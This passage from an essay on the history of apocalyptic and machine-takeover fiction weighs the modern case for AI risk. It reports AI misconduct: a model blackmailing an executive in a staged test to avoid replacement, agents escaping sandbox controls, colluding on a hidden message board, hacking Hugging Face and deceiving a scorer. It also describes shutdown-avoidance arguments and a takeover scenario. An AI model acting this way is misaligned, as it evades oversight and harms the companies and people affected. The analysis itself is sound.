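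The record outside English is patchier. Taylor and Dorin acknowledge in their article *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) that they searched mainly in English. Taylor's *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators* later added several writers they had missed, including the Hungarian Frigyes Karinthy. In Karinthy's *Voyage to Faremido* (1916), Gulliver leaves the First World War for a planet of musical machines, who regard organic life as a kind of disease. *The Revolt of the Machines* (1896), by the French writer Han Ryner, begins with an engineer who believes he can abolish all human labor. Together with Čapek, Dneprov and Lem, these writers show that the theme was never just British or American.

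Japan is the usual counterexample. The hero of Osamu Tezuka's comic *Astro Boy*, which began in 1952, is a kind, nuclear-powered robot boy whose Japanese name means "Mighty Atom". People often cite him to explain why Japan seems more relaxed about such machines. But in one of Tezuka's stories from the mid-1960s, a robot called the Blue Knight gets fed up with human cruelty and leads the other robots in a revolt to found their own country.

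## The present case for AI risk and what it rests on

Several of the scientists who first warned that machines might take control said they had read stories about it. Their successors have developed the warning into a longer argument. In 2025 and 2026, real AI systems began to provide evidence for parts of that argument, but this evidence is far from showing that AI will wipe out humanity.

### What Turing, Wiener, Good and Vinge took from fiction

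Turing (1951) reasoned in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion program, that machines would never die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He expected them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*, but he did not sound alarmed. He thought intellectuals would oppose such machines for fear of losing their jobs, but would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

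Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, relied on stories more heavily. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he complained that people dismissed Butler because they assumed a machine could produce only what someone had put into it. His counterexample was an IBM checkers program that used its past games to adjust how much weight it gave each feature of a position. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

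Wiener saw two dangers in such machines. They might act so fast that people would not know to switch them off until the damage was done, and they might carry out an order literally. He illustrated the second danger with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man uses a magic charm to wish for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener added that a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles, and that a machine trained on war games might win on points while the country it was defending perished. He concluded that people had better be sure the machine's purpose is the one they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it."

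Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied in the same journal four months later. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will of its own. Both men knew exactly what the program did, so their dispute was about whether a machine that learns has gone beyond its instructions, a question people still argue about.

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, gave fiction the most credit. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he explained how his "intelligence explosion" would begin. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design a better machine, and that machine a better one still. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the first machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good found it curious that hardly anyone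 made this point outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." He also cited a story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job.

Good was hopeful at the time, and he began his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He later changed his mind. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that in 1998 Good wanted to replace the word "survival" with "extinction". Good influenced fiction in turn, as a consultant to Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew.

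Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction novelist, predicted at a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards (*The Coming Technological Singularity*, 1993). Nine of the thirty sources he lists are works of fiction, including two of his own. He thought science-fiction writers might have been the first to feel the change coming, because their most careful attempts to predict the future kept leading to something they could not imagine.

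Vinge based his date on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The thirty years ended in 2023 without a superhuman machine, though he also gave a wider range, from 2005 to 2030. His arguments about control have held up better than his date. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly, and doubted that such captors could hold anyone for long. He also thought that rules like Asimov's, if strict enough to be safe, would make a machine less capable, so competition would favor more dangerous machines without such rules.

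Fiction contributed more to the case for AI risk than it did to the atomic bomb. Szilard learned no physics from Wells, but Good says that a central step of his argument was circulating mainly in science fiction. This is good evidence for the weak claim that stories supplied images and ideas. But each of these men also gave a reason that readers can examine without the stories, such as the fact that a program had beaten its programmer. The journalist Gilbert Burck (1964) made a similar distinction in *Fortune*. He traced the fear of computers to Frankenstein and the sorcerer's apprentice, but thought computers gave those fears "a reality and immediacy no other invention ever has".

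The strong claim that there would be little fear of AI without the fiction fits recent history poorly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the danger since the early 2000s, begins a long paper on the intelligence explosion with Good's paragraph. In a 2007 essay, he warned readers not to treat films such as *The Terminator* as evidence about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had long thought that machines cleverer than people were decades away. He said the performance of recent systems had changed his mind, and he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger.

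### The argument in six steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out one of the clearest versions of the modern case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the chance that each step of the argument would hold by 2070, assuming all the earlier ones did.

1. People will be able to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make plans and understand the world well enough to carry them out (65 percent).
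2. Companies and governments will have strong reasons to build and use such systems (80 percent).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40 percent).
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 percent).
5. Some of them will gain so much power that nearly all of humanity permanently loses control (40 percent).
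6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. The result depends heavily on steps 3, 4 and 5. Raising all three to 80 percent would give about 25 percent, while halving his original figures for them would give less than 1 percent. The figures are one man's judgments, so they are most useful for finding out where two people disagree.

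Step 3 is the least obvious. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numerical settings until its behavior scores well, rather than writing its aims into it line by line. Behavior that fools the scorer also scores well, so the system may end up pursuing a high score, or something else that happened to accompany high scores in training, instead of what the developers wanted.

The other part of the reasoning is that very different aims call for the same means. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even without a survival instinct. Money, computing power and access to other machines are also useful for almost any purpose. A system that can tell when people are testing it might behave well until the test is over, and its developers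 would then learn about the problem too late.

Unlike the plot of *The Terminator*, Carlsmith's argument does not require a machine that hates people. The system need not be conscious, so long as it can make effective plans. People could die as a side effect, much as animals do when a road crew clears a forest. Williamson's polite humanoids are much closer to this argument than the Terminator is.

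In one respect, though, the argument is bleaker than *The Terminator*. In the film, the human resistance defeats the machines, which is why the machines send a robot back in time. But step 5, which has the least evidence of any step, requires people to lose control permanently.

### What AI systems did in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of sixteen models from several developers. In one test, a model handles email for an invented company and learns from the messages that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and said it had seen no such behavior in ordinary use. The test shows that a model may choose a harmful method without being told to, but it does not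 measure how often this would happen in a real office.

More than a hundred experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out the following February. They warned that models had become better at telling tests from real use, which makes good test results less reassuring. They also judged that the systems of the time were not capable enough to escape human control altogether, and noted that experts disagreed about whether later systems would be.

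Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assess the AI agents they used internally. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without the company's knowledge or permission. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR documented dozens of incidents of misbehavior across the major companies.

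A far more serious incident followed in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

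METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes their findings. One agent decided it could not solve its task legitimately and set up a message board, although every agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 agents used the board that week, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

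Within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on all the tasks. But they mistakenly thought an automatic scorer would fail any agent that obviously cheated, so they spent days trying to deceive it. Some ended their own runs early to collect information for the others. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to find out how the scorer worked.

None of this required the agents to hate anyone. The investigators found that agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer, and at least one refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The case closely resembles Wiener's bottle factory, in that the agents pursued a test score by methods that nobody at OpenAI wanted.

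The investigation covered only July 7 to 13, although OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorized message boards in May. The investigators could not question the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down. They also relied heavily on other AI models to read the transcripts, including one that had played a small part in the attack. OpenAI did not pay them, but it did decide what they could see.

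People disagree about how much of the blame belongs to the models. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, a blog post, argues that the incident was more a problem of badly secured systems than of misaligned AI, and objects to writers who describe agents as "giddy with excitement". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives this view some support, reporting that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Better security would probably have stopped the attack, but it would not have changed what the agents were trying to do. The security news site CyberScoop reports that OpenAI itself called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security.

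The technology newsletter Platformer wrote that several scenarios researchers had once warned about "have become nonfiction". That is fair for step 3, since the agents sought access and information in ways their developers had not intended. It is not true of step 5, because the damage was nowhere near a trillion dollars, the agents were trying to pass a test rather than gain lasting power, and OpenAI was able to turn off the main model.

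Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured security tests. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) described a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's training and a longer delay to its largest planned training run. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused the training of its latest models in late September, after disclosing that agents had probed American government websites. Pausing takes time and costs money, so it is better evidence of real concern than speeches are. But OpenAI paused to improve its controls, and that does not show how likely its managers think extinction is.

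### The technical skeptics

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most complete case against these fears in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it. A new AI method likewise has to become a useful product, and then organizations have to learn to use it, which they do slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that however intelligent a system is, its power depends on the access people give it, and that people can limit that access, monitor the system and install automatic cutoffs.

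There is a good objection to stories about machines that follow orders too literally. A system that misunderstood its instructions as badly as Williamson's humanoids do would fail at small jobs, so it would soon lose its customers and nobody would trust it with large jobs.

The events of July 2026 support only half of this case. Ordinary precautions would have helped, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the two writers assume that people decide how much access a system has, and OpenAI's agents obtained access that nobody had given them. The slow spread of products also failed to protect against this, because the main model was an internal one that OpenAI had never released.

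In "Don't Fear the Terminator" (2019), Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton and Bengio. He and Zador said that evolution gave humans this wish because they are social animals competing for status, and that engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. Their argument is a strong reply to the film but a weaker one to Russell, whose robot resists being switched off only because that would stop it from fetching coffee.

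LeCun also objects that language models learn mainly from text and so lack the understanding of the physical world that planning requires. He therefore expects that they will not lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, step 1 will take longer, though some other kind of system might still reach it. His claim about planning has become harder to defend for work done on a computer. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found that agents could complete some tasks that would take people weeks. An agent can usually check its own results on such tasks, which is much harder to do in a hospital or on a building site.

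The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for years that language models make things up and fail on unfamiliar problems, and that making them larger will not fix this. He has also called for strict regulation, and in 2023 he signed an open letter asking developers to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months, though he is sometimes counted among those who think there is nothing to worry about. An unreliable machine can be dangerous if people depend on it. OpenAI's agents were both unreliable and highly capable when they misjudged how the scorer worked and broke into another company as a result.

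### "AI 2027"

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. An American company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its own research. A Chinese rival steals one of its models, and the race makes both governments reluctant to slow down. In 2027 OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system is deceiving them. The story has two endings. In one, the company carries on, and in 2030 the AI systems kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company goes back to a safer design and people stay in control, though a small committee gains enormous power.

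Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose their own endings, as Chesney did in "The Battle of Dorking", so neither ending is evidence of what will happen. Adding detail also tends to make a story seem more likely, although it makes the whole story less likely to come true. Unlike Chesney, though, they gave readers a way to check their claims by including dates and figures and publishing the research behind them. They chose 2027 as the most likely single year for the decisive advances, but several of them thought the advances would probably come later.

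In early 2026 the forecasters graded the story's predictions for 2025. Most of the events described in words were roughly on schedule, but the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the developments the story places between April 2025 and the end of 2027 would take until the middle of 2029. During 2025 the forecasters had already moved their own estimates to later dates, and in April 2026 they moved them earlier again.

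The forecasters graded their own predictions in public, which Ehrlich did not do with his famines. He simply moved them to a later decade. But the forecasters could only grade the opening chapters, which cover topics such as spending, test scores and programming. Accurate predictions there do not make either ending more believable, because both endings depend on how AI systems far more capable than those of 2025 would behave.

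## How the earlier fears compare with one another and with the fear of AI

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, machines kill nearly everyone. Such endings are rare in the works that historians of end-of-the-world fiction discuss most often, which are mainly about nuclear war and plague. Counts of these works show which fears writers focused on and when, but determining which dangers were real requires comparing the cases themselves.

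### The stories that historians remember

*Keeping Count of the End of the World* (Määttä, 2015) lists every work mentioned in thirteen short surveys of the genre from handbooks and encyclopedias. The list has 490 titles, from the *Epic of Gilgamesh* to recent zombie films. Nearly three-quarters appear in only one survey, and just 35 appear in four or more. *A Canticle for Leibowitz* comes first with ten mentions, and Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* has nine.

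Nuclear war causes the disaster in 16 of the 35 works and a pandemic in five. The others involve events in space, alien invasions, floods, and freak or unexplained occurrences. Määttä lists no machine takeover among the causes, and *R.U.R.*, "With Folded Hands" and *Colossus* are missing from the 35. *Make Room! Make Room!* and *The Sheep Look Up* are missing too, probably because such surveys focus on ruined worlds and discuss robots and dystopias under other headings. The choice of heading matters because some works fit more than one. Määttä counts *The Terminator* among the films set after a nuclear war, but a historian of robots would claim it too.

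Stoughton (2017), in *Writing the end of the world*, gets a similar result for fiction in English since 1947. Leaving out aliens and the supernatural, she finds three main threats: nuclear war, an untreatable virus, and natural disaster or climate change.

Määttä measured what scholars remember, not what people wrote or read. Most of the surveys he used are by British men, and scholars often borrow examples from earlier surveys. Four of the thirteen are entries in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, so a title could in principle be among the 35 without appearing in any of the other nine. The latest survey dates from 2013, too early to show whether AI has since become a standard way for the world to end. Still, the count weakens the idea that a single tradition moved from the bomb to the climate and then to AI. Stories about thinking machines had a separate history, and for most of the twentieth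 century they were a minor part of how people imagined the end of the world.

### Why the stories come in waves

Määttä also sorted the titles into five-year periods. The number of remembered works rises steeply in the early 1930s, the early 1950s, the early 1970s and the early 1980s, and falls in the late 1910s, the early 1940s and the early 1990s. The first two declines coincide with the world wars, when writers were busy, paper was short, and audiences may have had enough of ruined cities. Määttä suggests that these stories flourish while people expect a crisis, and lose their appeal both when it arrives and when times are calm.

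Gizmodo's *Here's How Apocalyptic Fiction Has Changed Over the Last Century* describes a fan's count, based on an incomplete Wikipedia list, in which war spikes as a cause of the apocalypse during the Second World War. Both counts could be right, since writers may have produced fewer memorable stories in those years but set more of them in wartime.

The theory explains the low points better than the high ones. More remembered novels date from the early 1930s than from any other five years before the Second World War. If writers had been responding mainly to the expectation of war, the peak should have come later in the decade, when many more people saw a war coming. The Depression fits the dates better. The theory is also hard to disprove, because people have expected some crisis in most decades.

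Other critics connect the waves with hard times in general. Derek Hill claimed in 1958 that every cycle of horror films had coincided with depression and war. In 1981 Noël Carroll linked the horror and science-fiction films of his day to feelings of powerlessness during inflation and renewed Cold War tension. Some explanations are specific to Britain. In John Wyndham's *The Day of the Triffids* (1951), most people go blind and walking plants hunt them, but a few resourceful survivors get to start again. Brian Aldiss called British novels of this type "cosy catastrophes". Jo Walton thinks they expressed middle-class resentment of workers who had just gained free schooling and health care, and Roger Luckhurst connects British disaster stories with the loss of the empire.

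There is some evidence that national mood matters. Between 1975 and 1989, the number of remembered British novels fell while the American number peaked. Soviet missiles threatened both countries throughout, so the danger alone cannot explain the difference.

Imitation also increases the number of stories. After the success of the *Mad Max* films, producers in Italy, Spain and the Philippines made low-budget copies, and Mick Broderick lists eighty films from the 1980s set after a nuclear war. Bellamy and Chesney had also inspired imitators a century earlier. Computer-generated images later made it easier to show the destruction of whole cities. A wave of stories can therefore reflect a frightening world, an unhappy country or one very profitable film, and it is impossible to tell which from the number of titles.

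### From comets to bombs

The causes of the disaster changed along with the number of stories. Vox (2010) writes in *The Death Wish of Humanity* that the first scientific visions of the end blamed nature, but writers soon began to ask how people might cause it. Chanda Phelan found a similar change when she charted 423 books, poems and short stories from 1826 to 2007 for a student thesis, which she describes in Gizmodo's *Research Reveals That Apocalyptic Stories Changed Dramatically 20 Years Ago*. Human causes first expanded after the First World War, when dystopias and robot rebellions replaced technological utopias. Nuclear war became a much less common cause after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and it never recovered. Pollution and global warming tended to become more common causes whenever nuclear war declined, and from the mid-1990s many authors did not explain the disaster at all.

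Phelan warned that when such patterns become too neat, "you've done something wrong." Natural causes overtook human ones at three points on her chart, and she could not say why. The First World War was not a clean break, either. HiLobrow's *Radium-Age Eco-Catastrophes* (2010) places the heyday of the natural-disaster story in the early twentieth century, on both sides of the war. Human-made destruction also appeared in fiction before the war. A character in Jules Verne's *Five Weeks in a Balloon* (1863) guesses that the earth will end when some enormous boiler explodes. In Mark Twain's *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court* (1889), a factory foreman sent back to the sixth century uses modern weapons to kill 25,000 men.

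The historian Warren Wagar read more than 300 works about the end of the world for *Terminal Visions* (1982). He divided the fears in them into personal ones, the dread of nature, and the dread of science and industry. He also argued that each author destroys the world to promote a particular view of life. In *Doomsday--And Beyond*, Watson objects that Wagar mostly takes the destruction literally and seldom asks whether it stands for something else. Counting works by what causes the destruction has the same weakness, since a story about a plague is counted under plague even if its author was thinking about class. This matters for the claim that such fears stand in for social stress.

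Bunk's *Apocalypse, Constantly*, a review of Dorian Lynskey's history of the subject, observes that the favorite methods of annihilation have changed with scientific progress. Writers began to imagine a comet striking the earth, for example, once astronomers started to understand what comets were. Science gave an old dread a new form, and the danger it described was real but very rare. Comets and asteroids do hit the earth, and one of them probably killed the dinosaurs. This is a reason to doubt that the fear is always the same and only the excuse changes, as people sometimes use the pattern to suggest.

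The mood of the stories has also changed. Wojcik (1997), in *The End of the World as We Know It*, says that most early secular visions of destruction promised a better society afterwards, whereas those written since 1945 tend to be bleak and absurd. Stories about survivors still often have a hopeful plot. The critic Gary Wolfe identified a common one in which survivors discover the disaster, cross the wasteland, start a settlement, defend it against the wilderness, and fight a last battle over how to live. Warnings that AI could kill everyone are closer to *On the Beach*, where nobody is left to rebuild.

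### "Apocalypse" in the newspapers

Newspapers provide more recent evidence of these fears than novels do. Erik Bleich and Christopher Star, writing in The Conversation, collected articles from The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post that used the word "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" between 1980 and 2023. They removed those about religion and entertainment, which left 9,380 that mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI.

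Nuclear war appeared in more of these articles than the other fears did until the end of the Cold War. Climate and disease both passed it in the 1990s, and climate was well ahead by the 2010s. Covid-19 then led to almost three times as many articles on disease in four years as had appeared in the previous decade. AI hardly appeared through 2015, but in 2023 it was in more of the articles than nuclear war for the first time.

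This supports part of the claim that AI is the current version of an older fear, since journalists now use a word for AI that they once used mostly for the bomb. But the count includes articles that make fun of the idea, and it measures attention rather than danger. Attention shifted from nuclear war to AI in the same years that Russia was threatening to use nuclear weapons over Ukraine. The older fears also persist. Bleich and Star cite a 2022 Pew survey in which 39 percent of Americans said they were living in the end times.

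### Nine fears side by side

| Fear | What came first | Who gave the warning | Had anyone demonstrated the mechanism? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist dictatorship and eugenics | Political programs, then novels attacking them | Novelists and political opponents | No, until governments tried them | Partly came true, mostly in countries the novelists had not expected |
| Invasion and scientific war | Real wars for invasion stories; fiction for air war | Officers, journalists, novelists, politicians | Partly, in the wars of the 1860s and 1870s | World wars came; the end of civilization did not |
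| Nuclear war | Soddy's lectures, then Wells's novel, then the chain reaction | Novelists and physicists, including some who built the bomb | Not in 1914; yes from 1945 | Two cities destroyed; a larger war avoided so far |
| Famine from overpopulation | Scholarship, beginning with Malthus | Biologists and novelists | Population growth, yes; unavoidable famine, no | The forecast of the 1960s proved false |
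| Pollution | Damage that people could see | Biologists and novelists | Yes | Partly averted in rich countries |
| Global warming | Laboratory science | Climate scientists | Yes, long before anyone detected the warming | Coming true; the eventual harm is still open |
| Year 2000 fault | Programming practice | Programmers, consultants, officials | Yes in single systems; no for a general collapse | Many faults repaired; the fear of collapse proved false |
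| Grey goo | An engineer's proposal, though stories of self-copying machines are older | Drexler and Joy | No | Nobody built the machines |
| AI takeover | Butler's satire, then fiction, then computer science | Computer scientists and heads of AI companies | Partly for unintended aims; no for permanent loss of control | Open |

Nine famous cases are too few for statistics, but they rule out some quick conclusions. Whether a fear began in fiction makes little difference to whether it comes true. Atomic bombs appeared in fiction before physicists built them, while the famines Ehrlich predicted never came, even though scholars had worried about overpopulation since 1798. So the fact that writers imagined hostile machines long before computers existed is not evidence for or against the fear of AI.

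A demonstrated mechanism is a better guide, but people can still misjudge the scale. Before 2000, engineers had proved that a wrong date could stop a reactor or a missile, but they overestimated how many chips would fail and how far the failures would spread. The present case for AI risk has a similar gap between the incidents of 2025 and 2026 and a permanent loss of human control.

Several of the warnings also depend on growth that feeds on itself, as in chain reactions, populations, Drexler's assemblers and Good's intelligence explosion. Projections of such growth are always alarming, but the outcome depends on what stops it. A uranium bomb blows itself apart before most of its uranium has split, but by then it has released enough energy to destroy a city. Population growth slowed because people chose to have smaller families. Nobody knows whether AI's self-improvement would stall early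 or continue far beyond human ability.

### A danger that resists correction

People who think AI is a different kind of threat often point out that it might act against attempts to stop it, which a bomb does not do. In the 1950s many Americans did imagine a nuclear war that nobody could stop once it began, and Wojcik describes the popular belief in a red button that could end the world as easily as a housewife started her dishwasher. But the reason nobody can call back a missile in flight is that it has no way to receive the order, not that it resists.

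With nuclear weapons, the opponents who adapted were human. When one government planned missile defenses, the other looked for ways to get past them. Germs also adapt, as bacteria do when they become resistant to a drug, but they cannot plan ahead or recognize a trap.

The closest precedent for a danger that plans ahead comes from political dystopias. The governments in *We* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four* spy on their opponents, lie to them and arrest them before they can act, and real dictatorships have done the same. But a dictator depends on soldiers and clerks who may refuse orders, and he eventually dies. Foreign armies can also remove him, as they removed Hitler. If an AI system ever controlled its own power supply and factories, it would not need soldiers or clerks and would not die of old age, and after a worldwide takeover there would be no foreign armies to remove it.

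The evidence so far is much more modest. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in a staged test, and the OpenAI agents tried to deceive a scorer. In both cases, software worked against a check on its behavior. But OpenAI could still shut down its main model, and nobody has ever had to defeat an AI system that could prevent its own shutdown.

A reviewer in The Spectator Australia finds AI the most unnerving way the world could end, partly because nobody knows how the machines would kill us. Everyone knew what a bomb or a famine would do, so this uncertainty is unusual, and it makes the warning harder to check. People who worry about AI often answer that a beginner can expect to lose to a chess champion without being able to predict the moves. That is true of chess, but applying it to AI assumes that the machine will be the stronger player, which is much of what they and their critics disagree about.

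### Warnings from the builders

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People had warned about their own inventions before, although it is strange for company heads to say this about their own product.

In June 1945, before the first atomic test, a committee of Chicago scientists led by James Franck warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race. The next month Szilard and about seventy colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the terms of surrender and refused them, but it probably never reached him. After the war, scientists from the bomb project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In 1955 Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell and others publicly warned that a war with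 hydrogen bombs might end the human race. One of the signatories, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, had left the project in 1944, when it became clear that Germany would not build a bomb.

The atomic scientists had less control over what they built than the heads of AI companies do. They worked for a government at war, which owned the weapon and could use it without their consent. The company heads decide what their firms build and profit from selling it, so some people suspect that their warnings are advertising, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. The suspicion is reasonable, but it does not apply to Hinton, who had left Google, or to academic researchers who give the same warning.

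Both groups have also given a similar excuse for continuing. Szilard feared that Germany might build a bomb first, and several AI companies say that if they stopped, less careful rivals would continue. Szilard's fear was sensible in 1939, but the German project never came close to a weapon, and most of the scientists kept working after Rotblat left. The AI companies' argument is easier to confirm because their rivals release their products, though each company is also one of the rivals the others cite.

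People have used religious language about the atomic bomb as well as AI. Wojcik quotes General Thomas Farrell, who watched the first atomic test and felt that people were tampering with "forces heretofore reserved to The Almighty". Other reports compared the explosion to the Second Coming. The bomb was real, so describing a danger in religious language doesn't mean the danger is imaginary.

The two groups differ most clearly in what they could calculate. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others understood the physics of the reaction well enough to work out that the burning gas would lose energy faster than it produced it, so the fire would go out. AI developers have no equation that predicts what a more capable system will try to do, so they have to rely on tests, which the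 systems may be able to recognize.

Even the bomb makers sometimes miscalculated. The hydrogen bomb whose fallout reached the Japanese fishing boat in 1954 was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers predicted, because they overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

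## What end-of-the-world stories do to audiences, governments and AI models

If fear of AI comes from fiction, frightening stories should change what people believe. Researchers have tested this with stories about nuclear war, climate and dictatorship, but rarely with stories about AI. They find that such stories are more likely to make people worry than to change their views on policy. A few stories also reached American presidents, who could act on them. AI models are now exposed to these stories too, because companies train them on enormous amounts of text. Researchers have begun to ask whether stories about hostile machines make the models behave worse.

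### "The Day After" and its viewers

The television film *The Day After* shows a nuclear attack on Kansas City and the slow deaths of people in nearby towns. Between 80 and 100 million Americans watched it on November 20, 1983. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons held viewing parties because they expected the film to win people over, and supporters of President Reagan's policy feared it would (Overpeck, *Remember! it's Only a Movie!*, 2012).

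Both groups were mostly wrong. In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the broadcast on the same evening. Views on weapons and nuclear war hardly changed. The only surprise was that support for Reagan rose, as support for leaders often does in a crisis. Crossen and colleagues also looked at messages to the White House, Congress and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement. According to an essay on Brewminate, callers jammed the White House phone lines that night. That may be true, but one evening of heavy calls doesn't show that a movement had formed.

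Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found many more effects. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought about nuclear war more, rated their chances of surviving one lower, and were less sure they would want to survive. They also felt less able to prevent a war, yet more of them said they intended to act against nuclear weapons, especially if they had seen the film.

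The two results are compatible, because one team asked mainly about policy within hours of the broadcast and the other asked about feelings and expectations over several weeks. But many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak found also appeared in people who had not watched, which they attribute to the controversy around the film. Other news may also have contributed, since Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast.

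The film also came too late to convert many people. Polls in 1982 already showed as many as eight in ten Americans in favor of a freeze, according to Overpeck. Powell, in a master's thesis on the period, notes that the expectation of nuclear war peaked in 1982 and was falling by the time the film appeared. The Nation's *It’s Time to Face Up to Our Nuclear Reality* credits the film with "an enormous impact" on the national conversation. That is easier to defend than a claim that it changed opinion, because people can talk about a film for weeks without changing their minds.

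### Climate and dictatorship

Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate change, surveyed Americans before and after *The Day After Tomorrow* opened in May 2004. In a national sample of some 500 adults, 83 percent of those who had seen the film were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72 percent of those who had not. But only about one adult in ten saw it in the cinema, and opinion in the country as a whole did not noticeably change. Part of the gap between viewers and non-viewers may have existed before the film, because people who already worry about the climate are more likely to go and see it. Leiserowitz adjusted for political views and other differences, but such adjustments cannot fully rule this out.

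*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments with nearly a thousand people. The researchers decided at random who saw what. Some participants read a passage from *The Hunger Games*, in which a rich capital forces children from poor districts to fight to the death, and then watched scenes from the film version. Others saw nothing. Everyone used a slider from 0 ("never justifiable") to 100 ("always justifiable") to rate various actions against a government that people consider unjust.

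Across the three experiments, the average rating for armed rebellion was 27 among those who had seen *The Hunger Games* and 20 among those who had seen nothing. Viewers also gave higher ratings to violent protest (27, against 21) and damaging property (34, against 28). Both groups rated civil disobedience at about 74. These ratings are points on a slider, not percentages of people who would take up arms, and the average participant still leaned strongly against violence. The story did not reduce trust in politicians, although a common complaint about dystopias is that they do.

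Jones and Paris also tried to identify which part of the story mattered. Neither violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* car-chase films nor real news footage of protesters clashing with the Thai police had a significant effect. They conclude that the plot, in which ordinary people rebel against a cruel elite, made the difference. This is plausible, but the evidence is uneven. In the experiment that included the Thai footage, *The Hunger Games* raised the ratings for armed rebellion and violent protest only about five points above those of people who were shown nothing, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiments recorded only immediate reactions, so they do not show how long the effect lasts.

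The finding most closely related to AI gives less support to the idea that fiction causes the fear. In an article for Good Authority, Jones and Paris report that the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young found that science fiction about killer robots did not affect the general public's attitudes toward autonomous weapons, though it seemed to influence people who consume a lot of science fiction. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* blamed novels and films for distorting public views of AI, but they were giving an opinion, not measuring an effect.

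### Headlines about extinction

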